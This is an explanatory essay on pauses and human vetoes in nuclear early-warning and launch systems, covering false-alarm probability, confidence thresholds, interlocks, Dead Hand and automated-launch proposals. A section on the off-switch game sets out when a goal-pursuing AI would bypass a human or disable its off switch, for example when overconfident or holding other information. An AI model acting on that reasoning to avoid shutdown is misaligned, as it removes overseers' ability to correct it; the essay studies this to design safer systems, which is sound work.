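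A second sensor that also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the first sensor's false alarms would confirm about three false alarms over the 274 years, along with the one attack. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore about 26%. This assumes that the sensors make their mistakes independently. If the cause of a false alarm in the first sensor also triggers the other sensor half the time, the second sensor would confirm about 138 of the 274 false alarms. The chance of a real attack would then be only about 0.7%, and the second sensor would lose nearly all its value.

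| Situation | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, no alarm yet | 0.001% |
| One alarm | 0.36% |
| Alarm, and a second sensor that shares half the first's errors agrees | 0.7% |
| Alarm, and an independent second sensor agrees | 26% |
| Alarm, and two further independent sensors agree | 97% |
| Crisis day, no alarm yet | 1% |
| Crisis, one alarm | 78% |
| Crisis, one alarm, but an independent second sensor detects nothing | 3.6% |

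The crisis rows assume that officials put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 per day. A single alarm from the same equipment then implies about a 78% chance of attack, so it leaves less room for doubt when tension is highest. According to Blair, NORAD once worked roughly this way. It gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could supply the second sign.

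Applying the base rate every time therefore doesn't always make a machine cautious. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100 per day, then 78% is correct. But nobody can measure that chance, so officials have to estimate it. Fear may lead them to estimate too high, which would make the machine's result too high as well. Designers could instead fix the figure at its peacetime value. The machine would then discount warnings throughout the crisis, including warnings of a real attack, and three independent sensors would have to report an attack before its estimate came close to certainty.

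In a crisis, a second sensor helps most when it detects nothing, because that lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 78% to under 4%. But the radars can't detect the missiles for about the first ten minutes of flight, so the lack of a detection during that time isn't evidence against an attack.

Analysts have applied this method to warning for decades. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the American warning system as a set of sensors that can miss attacks or report false ones. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) extends the approach to intelligence work, with a model that revises its estimate as each signal arrives and uses that estimate to determine whether to issue an alert.

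The same arithmetic shows how selective Sankaran's adviser would have to be. Suppose it objected to 95% of false alarms but also, because it is built to argue, to half of all real attacks. In the crisis, its objection would lower the chance of attack from 78% to only about 66%. If it objected to just 5% of real attacks, the chance would fall to about 16%. The adviser is useful only if it often doesn't object when the attack is real, and an algorithm trained only on false alerts would have no examples of real attacks to learn this from.

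### Confidence scores

The simplest way to build in a pause is to require a minimum level of confidence before the software acts. A trained classifier gives each possible answer, such as "missile" or "sunlight", a score, and the scores add up to 100%. Engineers calibrate the classifier by testing it on new examples and adjusting the scores until answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. They then choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong halt against the harm of a wrong action. If the top score is below the threshold, the software abstains and requests more data or refers the case to a person.

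Calibration holds only under conditions like those of the tests, and it can fail if the share of alarms that are real changes. There are no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to simulate them. Suppose they trained the classifier on a set of alarms in which half were simulated attacks. A score of 99% would then be accurate only if half of all alarms in actual use were real. If only 0.36% are real, the same evidence implies a probability of about 26%. Engineers who know the base rate can correct for this with one multiplication.

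Errors in the simulations are harder to correct. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that simulated attacks depend on intelligence about enemy missiles, and that engineers would have few chances to check the results against real events. A model fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one, and might do so with a high score, because the score reflects only what the model has learned.

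Missile launches in general are fairly common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the warning satellites, and hundreds may fly in a day during a war. So engineers can probably train software to recognize a missile, but training it to recognize a nuclear attack on the United States is harder.

The score also has to reach the people who need it, because there will be no pause if the next console turns a 60% score into a plain yes. Hayes was struck by how often the STRATCOM manual demands "unambiguous" information, and considers it misleading, if not delusional, to design a system around that expectation.

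### Unfamiliar input

A separate check can test whether the data resemble anything in the training set. One method describes each signal as a list of numbers, such as its brightness, duration and speed, and measures the distance from that list to the nearest training examples. Another compares the answers of several separately trained models, which tend to be similar on familiar data and to differ on data unlike any in the training set. If the distance or the disagreement passes a set limit, the software withholds its answer, even if its confidence score is high.

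This would work well for a new missile type or a broken sensor that produced nonsense. It would help much less with the best-known false alarms, because they looked familiar. The test scenario that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 simulated a Soviet attack, so it would probably have passed. The sunlight in 1983 looked enough like rocket exhaust for the satellite to register it as a launch.

A real attack, however, would be unlike anything the system had recorded, so the check might well flag it. A stricter limit would catch more strange false alarms but also delay more genuine warnings.

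### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to turn a model's scores into a set of answers that comes with a guarantee. The user picks an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and the procedure works like this:

1. Engineers set aside 999 past cases with known answers, which the model did not train on.
2. For each case, they subtract the score the model gave the right answer from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
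3. They sort the results and take the 990th smallest, which is 99% of 999 plus one. Suppose it is 0.97.
4. For a new case, the software keeps every answer whose result would be 0.97 or less, which means every answer that scores at least 3%.

If an alarm scores 90% for "missile" and 10% for "sunlight", the software keeps both answers, so it pauses. If the scores are 98% and 2%, it keeps only "missile". As long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the answers kept will include the right one at least 99% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though it will keep more answers and pause more often.

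But the 99% is an average over all cases, and attacks are so rare that software could miss every one and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can require a separate 99% for attacks, but that takes at least 99 examples of attacks. With fewer, the method has to keep "attack" as a possible answer every time, so it could never declare an alarm false. Simulated attacks could supply the examples, but then the guarantee would cover only simulated attacks. The guarantee also lapses if conditions change, as they would in a crisis or when an enemy was trying to deceive the system.

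### Independent confirmation

A confirmation rule turns dual phenomenology into an automatic condition. Each sensor's crew or software makes its own assessment, and the process halts unless the assessments agree. The calculation above shows how much the rule's effectiveness depends on the sensors' errors being independent, which varies with the type of error.

Hayes reports that STRATCOM rated its satellite coverage of a region as fully working only if two satellites could view the whole region from different angles. A second angle would probably have exposed the 1983 false alarm, which depended on one satellite's alignment with the sun. It would not have helped in 1995, when the rocket was real but its purpose was uncertain.

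Data fusion can also merge separate sources before anyone compares them. It combines measurements from several sensors into one result, which reduces noise and keeps the system working if a sensor fails. Richter and Tom warn that fusion makes it harder to trace which sensor detected what. Operators short of time may then trust a single high-confidence result instead of checking that two separate systems agree. Richter and Tom suspect that China's armed forces prefer fusion to separate confirmation, though the evidence is thin because China keeps its procedures secret. They discuss using a separate algorithm for each type of sensor as one remedy. The software that the Pentagon asked for in September would also fuse data from many sources, so its designers face the same choice.

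An automated check would also need direct access to the sensors. Crews caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 by consulting the sensors directly, and a check connected only to the crews' displays would have received the same false numbers.

The rule must also cover a missing sensor. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), Ukrainian drones have damaged Russian early-warning radar sites. If software treats a destroyed radar as a failure to confirm, an attacker can make it pause by destroying the radar. If it proceeds on satellite data alone, the radar check no longer protects against false alarms in wartime, when radars may be attacked.

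### Timers and interlocks

An *interlock* blocks a step until some condition is true. A microwave oven, for example, won't run until its door is closed. A timer is an interlock whose condition is that a set period has passed. Neither evaluates the evidence, so a convincing false alarm can't shorten the wait. Both are automatic rules, and SIPRI (2024) traces rule-based software in nuclear command back to the Cold War and describes it as predictable and transparent.

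In peacetime, the STRATCOM manual required crews who warned of regional missile attacks to take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, before a warning went out. In a crisis or a war, the site commander could reduce this to one. That may have been sensible when missiles were minutes away from troops who needed to take cover, but it removed the safeguard when crews were most likely to make mistakes. Even in peacetime, the same operator performed both actions while looking at the same screen, so the second action could catch an accidental press but not a mistaken belief that an attack was under way.

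A timed pause can end before any new evidence arrives, as when a five-minute wait runs out before radar can detect the missiles. A better design would resume the process when a particular event occurs, such as the first radar report, and would specify in advance what happens if that event never comes.

SIPRI suggests that a shutdown mechanism like the kind AI companies promised for dangerous models at the 2024 Seoul summit could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. Hayes found a similar procedure in the manual, which told crews whose equipment was producing false reports to disable its outgoing messages, if necessary, until someone had fixed the fault. A person still has to notice the fault, however, and the shutdown leaves commanders without part of their warning, which is safe only if the forces can wait.

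A hardware interlock is harder to bypass than a software one, which a later update can change. But interlocks are also subject to the always/never dilemma, that weapons must always work when their use is authorised and never otherwise, so governments usually want an override.

### Handover to a person

When software can't resolve an uncertainty, it usually hands the decision to a person. In a well-designed handover, the software stops acting, alerts someone, and shows them the evidence and the reason it stopped. If nobody responds in time, it moves to a safe state; a self-driving car, for example, can pull over. For a nuclear force, the nearest equivalent is to hold fire and ride out the attack, and how safe that is depends on which forces would survive.

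Handover is weak because it leaves the person with the hardest cases, little time and probably little practice. Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional American sergeant in 2028, who used to check each warning against the raw sensor data. New machine-learning tools have made that data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report the warning. The software is harder to question because it has correctly reported "no attack" day after day. But at the base rate used above, a program that always reported "no attack" would be right on 99.999% of days.

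The sergeant could not do what the crews did in 1979 and 1980, because the tools have removed the evidence the crews used. A handover needs to keep that evidence available and happen early enough for someone to look at it.

### The off-switch game

An interlock works on software that has no way to bypass it. But an agent that pursues a goal and can choose among many actions may have a reason to avoid a pause, because the pause could stop it from reaching the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such an agent would choose to leave its off switch alone.

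The game has one machine and one human. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It has three choices about an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth the average of *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

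Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A fully rational human would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The machine gains 5 by waiting, which is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

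Humans make mistakes, though. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer at a rate *e* in both directions. The good action now goes ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and the bad one slips through with probability *e*:

Value of waiting = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 50 × *e* = 9 − 14*e*

Waiting is better than acting when 9 − 14*e* is more than 4, that is, when *e* is below about 36%. If the human answered by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

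The limit of 36% depends on how sure the machine is. If it put the chance of a good outcome at 99% instead of 90%, it would estimate the value of acting at 9.4 and of waiting at 9.9 − 10.4*e*. It would then wait only for a human who erred less than about 5% of the time. If it were certain, it would not wait for anyone who ever made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and also finds that a machine without uncertainty has no reason to leave its switch working when the human is fallible. An overconfident machine is therefore dangerous here even if its goals are good.

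A machine can also be too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Any more uncertainty makes it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

Their own model of human error is more favourable than a fixed error rate, because people in it make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. With one plausible setting, the human in the example would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but allow the disastrous one less than 1% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 6.5. That model may suit a customer supervising a household robot, but a warning crew makes its highest-stakes decision with the most fear and the least time.

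### Costs, other sources and private information

The basic game assumes no penalty for asking. If asking carried a penalty of 3 units in the example, the human's error rate would have to be below about 14% for waiting to be worthwhile. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for asking and for overseeing, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as limited and examines when to use it.

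The game also assumes that the human is the machine's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this as a third condition for the result, along with a well-calibrated machine and a reasonably rational human. Early warning systems have many other sources. A machine that can read the radar data for itself has less to gain from an officer who is waiting for the same data.

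Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, software helps a person delete files. The person knows whether the computer has an old or a new operating system, and the software knows whether the deletion code suits the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

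| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the software always asks, the person has to answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. On the old system the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On the new system it is worth +2, so the person agrees. Overall, always asking is worth 1. If the software instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the value rises to 1.75. So a machine that shares the human's goals may do best by sometimes bypassing the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

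Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always defer without loss if the human has all of its information, and that it gains nothing by deferring if it has all of the human's. When each has information the other lacks, giving the human more can even lead the machine to defer less. An early-warning system therefore has reason to defer because officers have information it lacks, such as that an exercise is under way or that a satellite is new. Giving the system the news and the exercise schedule may improve its assessments but may also reduce its incentive to defer.

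Designers could instead give the machine a reason to pause that does not depend on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent several goals in strict order of priority, including one that tests whether the off switch still works. If that goal ranks above the task, no gain on the task can justify disabling the switch. This in effect restores the interlock along with its main drawback, which is that the machine would also obey a mistaken human.

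## The case against any pause

A pause that guards against false alarms also delays the response to a real attack, and an enemy can exploit the delay. The enemy could destroy a sensor whose confirmation the defender is waiting for, or attempt *decapitation*, killing the few people who can order retaliation before they do so. If the enemy expects this to work, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it, and the pause has made deliberate war more likely.

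Leaders who survive an attack might also choose not to retaliate. Firing back can't save the cities already hit, and it may bring a further attack on those that remain. An enemy who expects a leader to reason this way may doubt the threat of retaliation from the start. A reputation for hesitating could therefore be dangerous even if the leader would have fired.

### Throwing out the steering wheel

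The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that leaders can make such threats believable by giving up some control over the outcome. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip might kill them both, and the other may give in to avoid the risk. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the equivalent is throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

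A computer that launches nuclear weapons would be an extreme version of this. Unless its programmers had designed it to weigh the consequences, it would carry out a suicidal threat as readily as any other instruction, so an enemy could not hope that it would hesitate.

Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken has two limits. It works only if the other driver sees it, and it leaves the driver unable to avoid a pedestrian. Similarly, an automated launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it is switched on, and nobody can stop it if the attack turns out to be a false alarm.

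A threat also doesn't have to be certain to deter. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from an attack that went unanswered and lose 100 from one that brought retaliation. On average, attacking then loses more than it gains whenever the chance of retaliation is above about 1%. A government that might pause but would probably retaliate still deters an enemy who reasons this way. The case against pausing is strongest when the enemy thinks a quick strike would make retaliation almost impossible, or is so sure of being attacked that waiting looks worse than striking first.

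### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders had reason to worry about decapitation. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told an American interviewer in 1993 that knowledgeable Soviet officials did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. To address this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a backup launch system informally known as Dead Hand.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account of the system, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it and American officials who confirmed key details. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, which allowed the station to act without further orders. If the station then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would send a launch order to rockets that carried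 radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles would launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union tested the last part of this on 13 November 1984. A command rocket fired from Kapustin Yar relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and they seemed unremarkable at the time. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), which described it as "partially automatic".

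| Step | What carried it out | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the system in a crisis | Senior commanders | Main accounts agree |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure | Engineers designed them; witnesses disagree on whether an automatic trigger entered service |
| Checking contact with the leadership | Electronics, perhaps with officers confirming | Accounts agree on the check but not on who made it |
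| Deciding to send the launch order | Probably duty officers in a bunker | Disputed |
| Relaying the order | Command rockets, automatically | The 1984 test |
| Launching the missiles | Automatic, without local crews | The 1984 test, with one missile |

Sources disagree about whether the people in the bunker had a decision to make, which is the point that matters most for a human veto. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was automatic. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) instead describes a system that handed launch authority to a junior official in the bunker. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* places three duty officers there, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 report in *Wired*, mentions a single man with a launch button.

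Former Soviet officials gave a Pentagon contractor conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union had put an automatic nuclear trigger in place, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored a trigger but stopped work because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the trigger was in place but that commanders would activate it only in a crisis. Surikov's interview, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), supports Danilevich's account. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the trigger and two of his superiors had approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it.

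Surikov had little reason to claim falsely that his own design was rejected, and his account agrees with Podvig's, so people probably did make the final decision. But the record of Surikov's interview is a summary from the interviewer's notes, and no public document settles the matter.

It is also unclear how much judgment the officers could use. According to a 2009 post on Daily Kos, a political blog and a weak source for this, they had a checklist of three questions: whether the system was on, whether all communication with the leadership had stopped, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If that is right, the checklist did not cover whether retaliation was wise, so although the officers could have refused to act, the system gave them no reason to.

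### A dead hand that buys time

Perimeter, usually cited as the main precedent for taking people out of the decision, also allowed a pause. It could act only after nuclear weapons had exploded, so sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip would not have set it off. According to HF Underground's wiki page *Dead Hand System*, the system would shut down if the line to the General Staff still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack.

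Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which two Soviet veterans, including Valery Yarynich, an officer who helped perfect the system, told *Wired* that its purpose was to restrain their own side. A leader who faced an ambiguous warning would not have to launch at once, because Perimeter would retaliate even if the leader died. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, since Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders while staying secret but could frighten the Americans only if they knew about it.

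Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will come, but not necessarily within minutes. The United States sought to ensure retaliation by delegating authority to human commanders. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, they had authority to order a nuclear response if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

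### The American proposal

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system because the time to decide was disappearing. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and a RAND engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could also follow routes that radar covers poorly and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. If Russia or China believed that a president could not respond in time, they might risk a first strike.

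Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles near its enemies' borders, so that those enemies had as little time to react as Washington and more reason to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They conceded that AI has many failures and that no system can learn nuclear war through repeated practice, the way a program learns the board game Go.

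Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), is more specific. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise it without the president. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so.

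The argument for peacetime planning is the most persuasive part of the case. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time during a real attack. Choices made in advance, calmly and with advice, would probably be better. But manual mode already provides that benefit, and it still lets the president decide that the alarm is false.

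Automatic mode is harder to defend. Perimeter needed to detect nuclear explosions, whereas this system could respond to sensor reports of weapons in flight, so it could retaliate for an attack that had not happened. Faster processing also does little to help against weapons that are hard to detect. If a stealthy missile reaches its target unseen, a computer has no more information to act on than a president does. If the sensors pick up only a faint trace of the missile, automation leads to a quick launch based on weak evidence.

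To guard against false alarms, Lowther and McGiffin propose having several algorithms of different designs assess the data at each stage, with a person stepping in if they disagree. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. This protects against mistakes in the algorithms, but all of them could still be misled by the same false signal from one satellite. Keeping separate kinds of sensor, which they also want, would help more. But waiting for a person when the algorithms disagree is itself a pause, and an enemy who could confuse one algorithm could cause the delay that automation was meant to prevent.

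An enemy could also try to make an automated system fire by manipulating its inputs. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a system trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand such manipulation, which has proved very hard to achieve. Biased data is another danger. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its users fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears, and its results contributed to the Soviet alert during Able Archer in 1983.

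Automatic launch has few supporters, even among people who want more AI in nuclear command. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker who favoured AI in almost the whole system excluded automated weapons release. Speed also matters less if enough forces can survive a first strike, an alternative that Lowther and McGiffin list themselves.

### Testing the threat on members of parliament

No government is known to have used a fully automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

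Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if they detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's *credibility*. They also said whether Britain should cross it anyway, which measured the threat's *effectiveness*.

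The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. For the second run, in February 2024, with about 1,060 more, the researchers removed the statement that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because real systems might include an override. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both threats from this milder version, in random order.

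| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Up about 12 percentage points | Higher | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Effectiveness | Higher | Slightly higher, but not significant | About 9 percentage points higher |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Up about 13 percentage points | Higher | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

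In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Among the 117 members of parliament, support for crossing it was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time.

Oddly, members became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Members might also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The result could also be due to chance, because only one of the three main questions showed a clear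 difference.

Automating the nuclear threat also had less effect than making it explicit. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, members first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat moved their answers 0.39 points towards backing down on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat moved them a further 0.18.

### From a survey to a crisis

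Random assignment makes the public results good evidence that the description of automation caused the difference in answers. But the respondents knew the crisis was hypothetical. A prime minister in a real crisis would have secret intelligence and advisers, face demands from allies, and might be responsible for millions of deaths. Any of these could strengthen or erase the effect.

The scenario also removed the hardest part of Schelling's trick by stating that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove it had automated a launch, because it would not share the program's code and would have a reason to bluff. They argue that even a partly believed claim might work, but the experiments did not test that.

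The experiments also can't show that automation prevents nuclear attacks. They tested a threat meant to protect an invasion, which is much harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear strike on one's own country. Automation probably adds the most credibility where a threat is least believable, so it may mainly benefit aggressors. A government would also need to know how often such a system would launch by mistake before deciding that the extra leverage was worth having, and no survey can measure that.

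### Missiles and drone swarms

In conventional war, the argument against waiting for a person is often much stronger. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 20 seconds. Drones are slower, but there may be too many for an operator to handle one at a time. If radar detects 100 drones 10 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second, they will arrive in 200 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only 20 in that time. A person can still decide when to switch the defences on and what area they cover, but requiring approval for every shot would let most of the drones through.

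Missile interception differs from nuclear retaliation in several ways. An interceptor is useless once the missile has landed, whereas a submarine that survives the attack can retaliate hours later. A mistaken interception usually wastes ammunition. It can kill people if the target is an airliner or a friendly aircraft, but it does not destroy a city. Engineers can test interceptors against real targets and learn from frequent use, which they can't do with nuclear retaliation. An interceptor also protects people even if the enemy never believed it would work.

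Schwartz and Horowitz likewise distinguish autonomous drones from automated nuclear launch. They expect armed forces to use millions of drones, too many to manage without AI, and note that autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to jamming. They consider the risks much smaller because conventional drones are far less destructive than nuclear weapons.

Automating attacks is harder to justify than automating defences, because a commander can often delay a strike without the losses that would follow from delaying an interceptor. But speed helps attackers too. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that fighting in Ukraine has pushed Russia towards software that shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that faster conventional war could tempt a government to automate its nuclear forces, for fear of being defeated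 or losing its leaders before it could react. Faster strike weapons on the other side would add to that fear, though interceptors protecting the government's command posts would ease it.

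## The case for longer decision times

A president with six minutes and one recommended option has little real power to veto it, because there is no time to find out whether refusing is wise. A cautious automated system with the same deadline has much the same problem. It can wait for a second sensor, but if no report arrives within six minutes, it must either act on weak evidence or lose the chance to act. Advocates of longer decision times therefore care more about how much time is available than about whether a person or a machine decides.

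Their proposals would add very different amounts of time. The rough estimates below use Blair's timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, in which the president has to give the order by about minute 17.

| Proposal | Time it would add |
|---|---|
| End launch on warning | At least 10 to 13 minutes, until warheads explode; possibly hours or days after that |
| Switch off the silo missiles | Probably hours, for those missiles only |
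| Rely on submarines | Hours or days, as long as orders can reach them |
| Require a second official's consent | None; it uses up some of the time available |
| Improve crisis communication links | None, but an explanation might arrive within minutes |
| Build in a way to destroy missiles in flight | Up to about 30 minutes after launch |

### Waiting for an explosion

Satellites and radars can't show whether an incoming missile carries an armed nuclear warhead. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT point out that Russia test-fires unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also keeps nuclear missiles in silos. They argue that only a nuclear explosion can confirm an attack, so the president should wait for one.

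Montoya and Kemp tested the usual objection to longer decision times, that Russia could destroy the 400 American silo missiles before they fired. They simulated four sizes of attack, 10,000 times each, and assumed in Russia's favour that every missile worked and no explosion disrupted later warheads. About 205 American missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with every ballistic missile Russia has deployed.

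They then compared those numbers with the targets. If the United States launched on warning, it would need about 300 warheads for Russia's nuclear forces, two for each of 126 silos and four for each of 12 bases. That would leave 100 for other targets. But if Russia had already fired everything, those 300 warheads would hit empty silos and bases, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets. After a smaller attack, the surviving missiles would match the remaining targets less closely, because Russia would still have missiles worth destroying. But more American silo missiles would survive, and submarines would carry about 1,000 more warheads.

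In 2018 Congress asked for a study of presidential decision time. The House had wanted it to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, but the Senate agreed only to a broader question about time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote the resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They rejected giving up prompt launch, arguing that the ability to launch promptly complicates an enemy's planning, and that without it a president would lack an option in extreme circumstances, which enemies and allies would know.

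Besides launch on warning, Chambers and colleagues considered that a president might want to fire quickly after a limited nuclear strike, either to deter another or to destroy enemy weapons before the enemy used them. A government could keep both options and still promise not to fire until a nuclear weapon had exploded.

The Pentagon conceded part of the argument when it wrote in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response, because its forces can withstand an initial attack. Three former heads of Strategic Command have called for an end to launch under attack, and Common Dreams (2015) reported that American and Russian generals had jointly urged both countries to give it up.

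Decapitation is a more serious objection to waiting than the loss of silos. Montoya and Kemp assume that the United States would retaliate for a real attack whether or not it had waited, but surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order their launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend making command links and forces more survivable, which would also make it safer to wait, whether a person or an automated system is doing the waiting.

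### Switching off the silos

A promise to wait might not hold when the screens show hundreds of incoming missiles. Taking missiles off alert would remove the ability to launch them within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) proposes doing this with the safety switch already in every American missile silo. Turning a key in the switch opens a circuit and prevents a launch. To reverse this, crews would have to return to the silos, which would probably take hours.

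The switch would also protect against faulty equipment. Montoya and Kemp recount that in January 1984 a computer glitch led a crew to believe that a Minuteman missile was starting its own launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid to block a launch. The officer in charge later denied there had been any real risk.

American officials' main objection is the danger of a *re-alerting race*. In a crisis, the United States might put its missiles back on alert so that it could launch them before an attack destroyed them. Russia might take this as preparation for a first strike and do the same. Each side would then have a reason to fire before the other was ready.

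Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the "Re-Alerting Race"*, replies that the United States would have no reason to put the missiles back on alert, because its submarines would deter an attack without them. Wright would also remove launch-on-warning options from the war plans, so that no plan would require re-alerting the missiles.

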